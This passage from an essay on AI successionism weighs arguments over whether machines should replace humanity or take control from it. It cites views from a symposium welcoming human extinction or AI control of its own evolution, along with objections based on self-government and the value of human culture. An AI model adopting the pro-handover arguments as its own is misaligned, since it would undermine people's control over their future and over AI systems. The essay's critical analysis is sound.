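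Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, argues that machines could not simply be "more valuable", because value is always value to someone, and people are valuable to themselves. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to judge from the point of view of the universe. But conscious machines would be valuable to themselves too, so the argument does not show that people should win every conflict with them.

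Each side has also tried to discredit the other's beliefs by explaining why people hold them. Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), suggests that people who build AI while fearing the consequences feel an inner conflict, and that believing humanity deserves replacement is one way to relieve it. Evolution can explain loyalty to one's species just as easily. Neither explanation shows that the belief is wrong, though Kulveit's gives AI developers a reason to be suspicious of a belief that would make them more comfortable with their work.

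Most people have never agreed to be replaced by machines. At Faggella's symposium, a biologist wanted to merge people with AI and let the AI control its own evolution, and he accepted that only a select group would survive. Another guest, a researcher at a large AI company, did not mind if nobody survived, because AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Williams reports that even handing over control, which need not kill anyone, is extremely unpopular with the public.

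Shiller can reply that his version is voluntary and gradual. If each generation were half the size of the last, 8 billion people would fall below a thousand after 23 generations, or about 700 years. People would have many chances to change their minds, and objections to forced replacement would not apply. But even if each family chooses freely, its choice can leave others with fewer neighbours, schools and potential partners than they wanted.

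People could also lose control long before they died out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats succession as a case of humanity giving up the ability to set its own goals. Teslo similarly objects that rule by a benevolent AI would leave people little room to determine their own future, however well it treated them. Defenders of a handover answer that self-government is worth less if people use it badly. That will satisfy those who value self-government for its results, but not those who think running one's own affairs is part of a good life.

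**Things that only people do.** Leithauser argued in 1989 that art depends on mortality. *Gilgamesh* or a Japanese print of rice harvesters can move us, though they come from distant times and places, because we are as helpless against death as their makers were. Beings who could not die might make extraordinary art, but much of the art we now love would mean less to them.

Moravec answered that machines could keep a record of human culture, but even a complete recording of a choir would not keep people singing together. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep a particular valuable thing even when we could exchange it for something more valuable, much as a family might refuse to trade its old house for a better one. Someone who agrees with Cohen will see a loss if human singing ends, however good the machines' music is, while someone who thinks only the total amount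 of value matters will not. No discovery about machines would settle their disagreement.

Whether people have to make way for machines at all is a more factual question. Shiller's case assumes that the two must compete for limited resources. They might on Earth, but Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light, so machines able to live in space could leave the whole planet to people and give up almost nothing. A strict impartialist could reply that even this tiny share would support a great many more happy machines. Accepting that reply means believing that a slightly larger machine civilisation is worth the end of humanity.
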